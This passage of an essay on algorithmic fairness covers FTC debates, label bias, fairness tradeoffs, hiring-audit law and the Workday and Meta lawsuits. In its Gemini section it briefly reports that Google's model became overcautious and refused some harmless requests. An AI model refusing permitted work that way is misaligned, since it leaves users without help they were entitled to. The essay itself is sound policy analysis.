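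TechFreedom, a think tank that often opposes regulation, doubts that the FTC could enforce even this much. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that the agency cannot police a company's claim to be accurate without deciding what is accurate, which the First Amendment forbids. They recall that in 2004 an FTC chair refused to investigate whether Fox News' slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because he would have had to judge the news itself. Encyclopedia publishers promised impartiality for a century without the FTC checking their articles for bias.

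These objections apply mainly to chatbots. For decision systems, the ACLU (2026) argues that choosing whom to hire or house is conduct, not speech, so a ban on discrimination cannot suppress a truth. It also calls the choice between accuracy and non-discrimination a false dichotomy. Its example is a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified.

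Predictions and decisions differ from ordinary statements of fact. If a bank's software gives a woman a 20 percent chance of default and she repays, her repayment does not make the prediction false, and a decision to refuse her a loan would be neither true nor false. But a probability can still be a better or worse estimate. Suppose a vendor's model puts an applicant's risk at 15 percent, and the vendor changes the figure to 10 percent because of the applicant's race and sells it as the model's best estimate. The vendor has misinformed the bank, whatever the motive. The FTC's argument applies to decision systems most strongly in cases like this.

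*Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey discrimination law, so obeying it cannot deceive them. It cites a poll in which 75 percent of people supported making companies prove that AI used for jobs, loans and housing does not discriminate. The poll shows what people want the law to require, which is not quite the same as what they think a score means.

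The FTC already acts against some false outputs without judging anyone's ideology. The ACLU cites the FTC's cases against RealPage and RentGrow, whose tenant-screening tools supplied inaccurate information. Some of RealPage's reports wrongly linked applicants to criminal records. Court records can show whether someone has a conviction, but it is much harder to say what an accurate ranking of job applicants would be. The digital-rights groups think accuracy becomes an incoherent idea when applied to a language model's behaviour as a whole.

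### Google's Gemini images

The clearest case of a fairness correction producing falsehoods came from Google's Gemini chatbot in February 2024. When users asked for images of German soldiers in 1943, some of the people it showed in wartime German uniforms were Black or Asian. It also generated images of American founding fathers and popes of implausible races. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people within weeks of launching the feature, and restored the feature to some users that August with a new model.

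Prabhakar Raghavan, the executive then responsible for the product, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Google had a reasonable aim. A request for a picture of a doctor has no single right answer, and a generator that nearly always draws a white man gives a misleading impression of doctors. Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers had this fault. But the historical record limits what an accurate picture of German soldiers in 1943 can show, and Gemini applied the same preference for variety to both requests. Users could not see the instruction, so the case fits the FTC's description of undisclosed steering fairly well.

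It is weak evidence against Colorado, however, because no state had required the tuning and Colorado's new law excludes systems that are not meant for consequential decisions. Audits of hiring prompts are a closer parallel. They found that several recent models favour Black or female names on otherwise identical applications. Developers may have overcorrected there too, although the audits do not establish the cause. In those tests, removing the gap would make the outputs reflect applicants' qualifications more accurately, so a rule against discrimination and a demand for accuracy would require the same change.

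### Accuracy about the record and about the person

Much of the argument depends on what an output is supposed to describe accurately. A hiring model can accurately predict a recorded label, such as a supervisor's ratings. It can also accurately predict how well someone works, which the ratings are meant to measure. A third kind of accuracy concerns the conclusions people draw from the outputs, such as how able women are compared with men. A model can predict the label well and still do badly on the other two, as the health-care score did when it predicted patients' costs accurately but misjudged how ill they were.

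A correction can look like a distortion when it actually undoes one. In one example, two groups each have 200 workers, and half of each group are good at the job. In both groups, 100 people have strong references, of whom 80 are good workers, and 100 have weak references, of whom 20 are. Supervisors rate everyone in the first group correctly. In the second group they overlook 40 percent of the good workers at random, so only 48 people with strong references and 12 with weak references are recorded as good workers.

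A model trained to match the records approves anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of a good rating. In the first group, 80 percent of people with strong references have good ratings, so the model approves them. In the second group, only 48 percent of people with strong references do, and the model rejects everyone in that group. If a regulator requires equal opportunity, meaning that people recorded as good have the same chance of approval in both groups, the model must also approve people with strong references in the second group.

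| Second group only | Right according to the records | Right about who works well |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (rejects everyone) | 140 of 200 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Corrected model (approves strong references) | 136 of 200 (68%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

The correction raised actual accuracy by 30 points, though an engineer who checked only the records would report that it had lowered accuracy by two. It worked because the supervisors overlooked good workers at random, so the good workers who did receive good ratings were a fair sample of all the good workers. Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl proved in 2019 that, under several assumptions of this kind, training on biased labels with an equal-opportunity rule recovers the model that performs best on the true labels.

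The same records could also be correct. If the second group really had only 60 good workers, the correction would lower true accuracy from 70 to 68 percent. As with Amsterdam's labels, only an independent check could show whether the records are correct.

*Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, by NCLC, a centre that represents low-income consumers, argues that the FTC wrongly treats every attempt to deal with bias as a loss of accuracy. This objection is sound, but it would be just as wrong to assume that removing a disparity always improves accuracy.

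### Changing a score and changing a decision

Whether a correction misleads anyone also depends on where the developer makes it. For example, from 1981 the US Employment Service encouraged state job centres to report applicants' results on its aptitude test as percentiles within their own racial or ethnic group. An employer who saw that a Black applicant had scored at the 70th percentile learned how the applicant compared with other Black applicants, not with all applicants.

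In 1989, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the practice of adjusting scores on an employment test by race. It found that the test predicted job performance only modestly, so ranking by raw scores would screen out capable minority applicants more often than equally capable white ones. The committee supported the adjustment but recommended that employers also see each applicant's estimated chance of performing above average. Reporting both numbers would have kept the adjustment from hiding the test's prediction. Congress banned the adjustment of employment-test scores by race in 1991 on grounds of equal treatment, an objection that reporting a second number would not have resolved.

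A developer who wants more equal error rates has little technical reason to alter the estimates. In thousands of model evaluations published in 2024, André Cruz and Moritz Hardt found no fairness method that gave a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates than training an ordinary model and then setting thresholds by group. Anyone can then inspect both the risk estimate and the rule for acting on it. Separate thresholds also treat groups differently in the open, which is honest but may be illegal. A company that fears a lawsuit might prefer a method that hides the adjustment inside the model, which would be worse for truth.

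### What fairness rules have cost in practice

A correction can make decisions worse even if it falsifies nothing. In 2017 Sam Corbett-Davies and four co-authors estimated this effect for bail decisions in Broward County. They imagined detaining the 30 percent of defendants with the highest predicted risk of violent reoffending, which would have jailed 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white ones. They then imposed three fairness rules in turn, keeping the total number of detainees the same.

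| Rule | Detainees who were low-risk | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates among people with the same number of past convictions | 10% | 4% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |

"Low-risk" here means the defendant would have gone free under the single threshold. Each rule jails some of these people to release others who are more dangerous. The estimates of danger are the same throughout the table, so the rules reduce public safety but don't distort the truth. The figures also rely on arrest records, so they share the weaknesses of that label.

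Kit Rodolfa, Hemank Lamba and Rayid Ghani got a much more encouraging result in 2021. They studied public programmes with limited places or staff, including mental-health outreach to people at risk of returning to jail, housing inspections and support for students likely to drop out. They set a separate cut-off for each group so that the model identified the same share of the people in need in every group. This greatly reduced the disparities and barely lowered the share of selected people who turned out to need help.

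Simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a programme has 100 places, the ten people just above the cut-off each have a 40 percent chance of needing help, and the ten just below have a 39 percent chance. Swapping all ten costs the programme

10 × (0.40 − 0.39) = 0.1

of a correctly chosen person. The cost grows as the swaps reach further from the cut-off. If the people coming in had a 20 percent chance, the same ten swaps would cost two correct choices. The bail rules required large shifts of this kind because the groups' predicted risks differed so much.

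The two studies also used different fairness rules and dealt with different decisions, so neither gives a general estimate of what is lost by imposing a fairness rule. An agency would have to calculate the loss for its own programme, which takes little work once it has a list of risk estimates. Rodolfa's team studied programmes that offer help or direct inspections, where a wrong selection usually does less harm than a wrongful night in jail.

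### Equally accurate models with smaller gaps

A developer can sometimes reduce a gap between groups without losing accuracy, because many different models predict about equally well. Suppose one lending model refuses 40 creditworthy applicants from one group and 60 from another of the same size, while a second model refuses 50 from each. Both make 100 such errors, so a developer who looks only at the total could pick either, and may never notice that the choice affects how the errors are divided between the groups.

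In 2022, Emily Black, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas drew attention to the fact that equally good models can have different disparities, under the name "model multiplicity". If an equally good model with a smaller disparity exists, a company can hardly say that accuracy requires the larger one. In 2024, Eric Auerbach and co-authors developed a statistical test for whether a disparity can be reduced without losing accuracy. They applied it to the data behind the health-care study and rejected the hypothesis that reducing the disparity would make predictions less accurate.

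Benjamin Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas showed in a 2025 paper that definitions of a less discriminatory model are unreliable if they use only the data the model was built on, because a model can look fairer on that data but lose the advantage with new applicants. Choosing a better model also cannot remove every gap, since the proofs that fairness criteria conflict apply to all models.

People may also disagree about what counts as equally accurate. The online lender Upstart let an independent monitor look for alternatives to its credit model. The monitor's final report in 2024 described an impasse, largely over how big a drop in measured performance must be to count as a real loss. Statistics can be used to estimate how uncertain the drop is, but not to decide how much profit a lender should give up for a smaller racial gap.

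### True statistics that it may be wrong to use

Some group disparities remain after every check of the label and every search for a better model. Philosophers disagree about whether ignoring these disparities is a kind of self-deception.

Tamar Szabó Gendler argued in 2011 that it may be impossible to be both fully rational and fair in a society divided by race. She discusses the historian John Hope Franklin, who was hosting a dinner at his Washington club in 1995 when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the Black men she had seen in such places were probably staff. Gendler thinks that people in such a society must either ignore base rates like this one, and so lose information, or take them in and work to resist the associations that follow.

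In an invented example, the club has 30 Black men, 27 of them staff, and 200 white men, ten of them staff. Someone who assumes that every man is a guest is correct for about 84 percent of the men, while someone who assumes that Black men are staff and white men are guests is correct for about 94 percent. But the second person insults all three Black guests and none of the white ones.

Franklin's reply to the woman pointed to a way out. He told her that the club's attendants were all in uniform. Anyone who looked at clothes would have been right every time, and knowing a man's race would have added nothing. In the notation used earlier for fairness criteria, with X for everything else the system knows about a person, ignoring group membership costs no accuracy if

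P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = b) for every x

Gendler's dilemma therefore shrinks as individual evidence improves. In 2011 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices, even though young men have more car crashes. Car insurers can recover much of the lost information from devices that record how someone drives. Pension insurers have no equivalent, because no device can show how long a particular woman will live. Women live longer on average, so a single price means that men pay for part of women's pensions. Here using accurate information does conflict with treating people equally. However, the rule only restricts how insurers set prices, and they are still free to say that women live longer.

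Acting on a true prediction can also be wrong if it adds to an earlier injustice. Deborah Hellman gives the example of insurers that refused to cover victims of domestic abuse because they expected the victims to be more likely to die early. The prediction may have been correct, but acting on it made the victims suffer again for what someone else had done to them. Hellman thinks people have a reason not to compound an injustice, though other reasons can outweigh it.

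In *Evidence Without Injustice*, which contrasts crime forecasts with camera reports, Michele Loi, Marcello Di Bello and Nicolò Cangiotti argue that it is morally worse to punish people using evidence that is informative only because of injustice than using evidence that would also be informative in a just society. They do not claim that a forecast which fails this test is false, so someone who accepts their view can leave the risk estimate alone and object only to what police do with it. The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe the just society, and people will disagree about which statistics would still hold in it.

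The distinction between punishing and helping may be more useful than the test. A county that predicts who will return to jail can use the same estimates to detain people or to send them a mental-health worker, and past injustice is a much weaker objection to the second use. But some decisions have no helpful version. A judge who ignores an accurate warning about a dangerous defendant, because poverty and discrimination helped make it accurate, puts other people at risk. Many of them are likely to live in the defendant's neighbourhood and to have suffered the same injustice.

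## What bias audits and discrimination law have achieved

Lawmakers have acted on some disparities even though philosophers still disagree about which ones are wrong. New York City makes employers measure and publish some of them, and American discrimination law lets people sue over others. Neither approach has yet produced much public evidence about how hiring software treats applicants.

### New York City's audit law

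Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has banned employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and gender category. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this as the category's selection rate divided by the rate for the category that the tool selects most often. For example:

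- Group A: 120 of 400 applicants selected = 30%, so the impact ratio is 30/30 = 1.00
- Group B: 45 of 250 applicants selected = 18%, so the impact ratio is 18/30 = 0.60

The impact ratio is demographic parity written as a fraction, so it does not depend on who could do the job. A tool that picked a fifth of applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 but would reject about four fifths of the best candidates. The ratio can also make a gap look small when a tool approves nearly everyone. In the audit by Gao and co-authors, GPT-3.5-turbo would have an impact ratio of about 0.98 for Black candidates, although the gap in its rejections was much larger.

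Local Law 144 requires an employer to disclose a low ratio but not to raise it. The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) discusses further problems with the reliability of the data and the range of people covered. The required ratios do not cover age or disability, for instance.

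Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Groves and co-authors found only nineteen published audits from the law's first six months, and Lucas Wright and co-authors titled their 2024 study of it *Null Compliance*. A missing audit is hard to interpret because the employer may not use an AI decision tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law.

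New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's enforcement up to June 2025. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed. The department had found one. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews.

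The department had particular trouble catching employers that ignored the law entirely, neither disclosing their use of AI nor posting an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Complaints could not make up for this, because applicants often did not know that software had screened them.

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised improvements. Another city law, the New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more published ratios, but only a different kind of audit would show whether the tools choose good workers.

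### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. In *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports his claim that he applied without success for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, which raised the question of whether anyone had read the applications. The plaintiffs also argue that his résumé could have signalled his race because it listed Morehouse College, a historically Black college.

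These facts are a reason to investigate, but alone they are weak evidence. In 2024, employers using Workday's recruiting software received more than 356 million applications and made more than 27 million job offers, about one for every 13 applications. Someone with that chance each time would almost never be rejected 100 times in a row, but someone with a 2 percent chance of an offer each time would have about a 13 percent chance of it. Morehouse also may not have counted against Mobley, since the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates linked to historically Black colleges, though those models were not Workday's.

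Workday's main defence has been that employers, not Workday, decide whom to hire. After an initial defeat, Mobley amended his complaint, and Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in 2024. According to the law firm Akin, the court accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers because they had plausibly delegated to it the rejecting and advancing of candidates. Other vendors can therefore also face discrimination claims even when they are not the employer.

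Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, which left the disparate impact claim. HRMorning's *AI Hiring Discrimination* explains that applicants can bring such a claim without proving that they were qualified or likely to get the job, because the harm is losing a fair chance to compete. But to win, they must link a gap between groups to a particular practice, here the software's scoring or ranking. Workday could still try to justify the practice.

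In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs since September 2020, and more than 15,000 have joined. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard at this stage as a low bar. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that courts examine collective actions much more closely once the two sides have exchanged evidence.

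Workday then argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants, citing Congress's failed attempts to extend it to them. Lin disagreed, according to HR Dive. In July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that question before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case in two ways. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that applicants can use California's discrimination law wherever they live, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities by relying on proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission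 to add it.

These rulings establish who may sue, and under which laws, if the allegations are true, but they do not decide whether the software discriminates.

The parties now dispute whether applicants can sue as a group. In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's argument that the classes would cover millions of people who applied for thousands of jobs at hundreds of employers. Each employer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and the three features at issue came from two different companies. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

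Workday's statistical point is sound. If two employers treat older and younger applicants identically, but older people apply mostly to the more selective one, older applicants can have a lower selection rate overall.

| | Over 40: applied | Over 40: advanced | Younger: applied | Younger: advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective employer | 900 | 90 (10%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| Less selective employer | 100 | 50 (50%) | 900 | 450 (50%) |
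| Both together | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 1,000 | 460 (46%) |

The combined figures give older applicants an impact ratio of 0.30, although neither employer treats them worse. Combining employers can also hide a real gap if the software favours older people at one company and younger people at another. Group comparisons are still worth making. A statistician can compare applicants for the same job and then combine the results across jobs, if somebody supplies the records.

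### Why applicants struggle to get evidence

In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday give the plaintiffs the data from its own bias tests or its customers' data on applicants. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, she found that the tests were confidential communications between lawyer and client, because Workday's lawyers had selected the test data to give legal advice and the company had not submitted the data to a regulator.

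Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Beeler held that telling people the tests exist does not oblige the company to reveal the results. Maatman and his co-authors, whose firm advises employers, recommend putting lawyers in charge of bias testing for this reason. Their advice is sensible for a company that fears a lawsuit, but the people with the strongest interest in the results may never see them. A company could not use this method to hide a ratio that it must publish by law, which is a point in favour of mandatory audits even when the required statistic is crude.

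Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain its customers' applicant data on demand. When the plaintiffs asked customers for the data directly, some replied that Workday should supply it. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate. She did order Workday to produce reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal agencies, because it uses the same tools to hire its staff and the reports might show whether it knew of a disparity.

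Workday now cites the missing evidence in its defence. It says the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include applicants' ages, that their expert did not analyse age or give an opinion on what caused the rejections, and that nothing shows its AI scored most of the 15,000 people in the collective. Workday may be right about the evidence. But if applicants cannot see whether an employer switched on a feature, their lack of proof is weak evidence that it did not affect them.

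Workday also points out that people in the collective describe the same outcomes, rejection or no response, at 112 employers that used one of the features and at nearly 500 that did not. This comparison is limited because people generally join such a lawsuit after employers turn them down, so their accounts would mention rejections at both kinds of employer even if the software made rejection more likely. A useful comparison would include successful applicants and measure whether the gap in outcomes between older and younger applicants was wider at employers that used the features.

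### The Meta layoffs suit

Employees can face even greater obstacles than applicants. In July 2026, 26 workers sued Meta over their selection for layoffs that covered about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce. They claim that Meta used AI systems, activity monitoring and algorithmically assisted performance rankings. According to Fortune (2026), they argue that workers on medical or family leave cannot build up many of these scores, and that Meta made no allowance for this. If so, Meta applied the same rule to everyone but could still have put people with disabilities at a disadvantage.

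Meta says that humans made every decision. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs, partly because losing a job did not amount to the "irreparable harm" that an emergency order requires. He also had no evidence contradicting the company's account, since the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened". The workers' lawyers publicly asked current and former Meta employees for information.

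Like most American workers, the 26 had signed agreements to settle disputes through arbitration, a private process without a jury. Wiessner explains in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* that such agreements rule out class actions and keep evidence confidential, so a worker who proves a tool discriminates may be unable to tell colleagues. Applicants have no such agreement with Workday, which helps explain why that case has progressed so far in open court. In August, Orrick said the Meta workers seemed unlikely to win a longer-lasting order and that arbitration was probably the better place for their claims (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

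A shortage of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that workplace AI rarely discriminates. Government investigators could uncover some of what individuals cannot, but federal agencies have been pulling back. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley in 2024 and cited its own guidance on AI and disparate impact. That guidance has since been deleted. The FTC is also dropping disparate-impact claims. The laws that private plaintiffs rely on remain in force, but these decisions leave more of the investigation to people with no power to inspect a company's software.

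### Whether an algorithm is the right thing to test

Even perfect access to the data would not satisfy Narayanan, who argues that fairness belongs to a whole decision-making system, including the staff, the rules, the people affected and the society around them. In his view, asking whether the algorithm alone is fair is effectively a category error.

Narayanan illustrates the point by imagining that ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS's error rates. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they have not committed, or to using scores that defendants cannot understand or challenge. Both objections are non-comparative, and he argues that researchers, journalists and campaigners have concentrated far too much on comparative ones.

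Hiring audits are his main example. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of no vendor that has let independent auditors check whether its product predicts job performance. A tool could treat every racial group equally and still fail to predict performance. Some tools score personality from recorded video or from games in which candidates decide when to pop a virtual balloon. When journalists tested Retorio, a video tool, it scored the same recording much higher after they digitally gave the candidate glasses or put a bookshelf in the background.

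Narayanan thinks such tools do harm even without a disparity, because they make people perform for a machine to get work. Employers use them mostly for low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers and psychologists who build them. An audit of a single product cannot detect that difference between occupations.

His doubts are well founded for video scoring and personality games, but the Philippine interview trial and Cowgill's experiment suggest that some hiring software does work. Trials like these test whether the software works, which a bias audit does not. A trial and an audit could be combined with little extra effort, because both need records of who applied and what happened to them.

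### Changing the institution

Some critics want to change the institution instead of the software. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), Virginia Eubanks warned that technology in social services distracts from the underlying problem that society's approach to poverty does not work. Narayanan extends her argument to hiring. He thinks automated screening lets companies avoid admitting that they do not know how to choose good workers. On this view, a fairness correction is "a bandage for a bandage", because the software is itself a bandage on a broken process.

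The Dutch childcare scandal fits this argument, since a fairer risk model would have left the all-or-nothing repayment rule in place. Bail is another case where a basic policy choice may matter more than the fairness of the score. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even short periods in jail do grave harm, and the researchers concluded that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's terms, the harm of detention, c, is larger than courts assume, so the threshold c/b should be higher. For example, if a spell in jail is half as bad as the crime it might prevent, a judge should detain only people with at least a 50 percent risk, which is far above the average risk of violent re-arrest for either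 Black or white defendants in Broward County. Such a threshold would probably keep many more people out of jail than equalising error rates while detaining the same number of people.

Agencies can also ask whether a predictive model is worth buying. Suppose a council can afford to help 100 people, and half of those it picks with a simple rule need the help. A predictive model raises that share to 60 percent but costs as much as 20 places. The council could then help only 80 people, and would reach 48 in need instead of 50. Juan Carlos Perdomo has shown that, under certain conditions, expanding a programme does more good than improving its predictions.

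It is less clear that fixing algorithms delays deeper reform. Narayanan acknowledges that this is hard to test, and that campaigns to reform particular institutions, such as criminal justice, seem to have a mixed record. People who face a biased score this year can also reasonably want it corrected without waiting for deeper reform.

### How much inequality to correct

In 2016 journalists found that white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates existing inequality, but he sees no technical way to decide how much of that inequality a retailer should have to offset. People can devise a definition of fairness to support almost any answer.

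He therefore thinks the question belongs in democratic politics, and that campaigners were wrong to present contested values as technical standards. Barocas warned in 2017 that many fairness methods might be affirmative action in disguise and would meet resistance once people noticed. The federal campaign against Colorado's first AI law suggests he was right about the resistance.

But legislators have already settled part of the question by making some unjustified disparities unlawful. Courts cannot apply those laws without measuring the disparities. Voters also need these measurements to judge whether the law requires too much of companies or too little.

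### Appeals and their limits

Narayanan would put more effort into explanations, appeals and other protections for individuals, which would have helped many of the people falsely accused in the welfare scandals. He argues that organisations resist such protections more than statistical corrections because appeals require staff, which automation is supposed to reduce. Vendors often promise full automation, then point to fine print about human review when something goes wrong. He calls the European Union's AI Act a comprehensive approach to accountability for high-risk systems, but thinks it remains to be seen whether companies will respond with more than "compliance theater".

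In the United States, job applicants are seeking a similar right in court. In January 2026 they sued Eightfold, whose software screens candidates for companies such as Microsoft and PayPal. They argue that its assessments are like credit reports, so the law should let them see the information and correct mistakes, according to Fortune (2026). Unlike Mobley, they do not rely on a difference between groups. If they win, someone whose file contains a false work history could have it corrected without showing that the software treats any group unfairly.

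Appeals work only for people who know that a system has judged them and can tell that something is wrong. The patients whom the health-care score passed over would have had little to appeal against, because nobody had accused them of anything and they had no way of knowing that healthier White patients ranked higher. Researchers found the fault only by comparing thousands of patients. An applicant whom a ranking places slightly too low at every company would be just as unlikely to notice the error.

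### Repairs that followed from measuring disparities

Narayanan himself credits the fairness movement with several improvements. Amazon scrapped an experimental résumé screener after finding it was biased against women. Police in the English city of Durham changed a risk tool over concern that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System to address discrimination in how Facebook delivered advertisements. He says none of this would have happened without public scrutiny and, where necessary, legal action or the threat of it.

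The repairs to the health-care score and the tax audits, described earlier, support the same reply. In both cases, the size of the disparity drew attention to the problem, and further analysis traced the disparity to the choice of what to predict.

*Fairness and Machine Learning*, which Narayanan co-wrote, takes a similar position, treating fairness measures as diagnostics rather than constraints that a system must satisfy. Adjusting a system to improve its score on a measure does not fix the underlying problem, but the measure is still useful for detecting it. Narayanan's criticism applies most strongly to audits that only report a ratio, and less to investigations that use a gap between groups to find a fault.

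But the repairs also need checking. Scrapping Amazon's screener did not show that its recruiters treated women any better. Narayanan qualifies the Meta example by citing a 2025 outside evaluation by Imana and co-authors. Amsterdam's reweighted model also looked fairer until the city tried it on new applicants.
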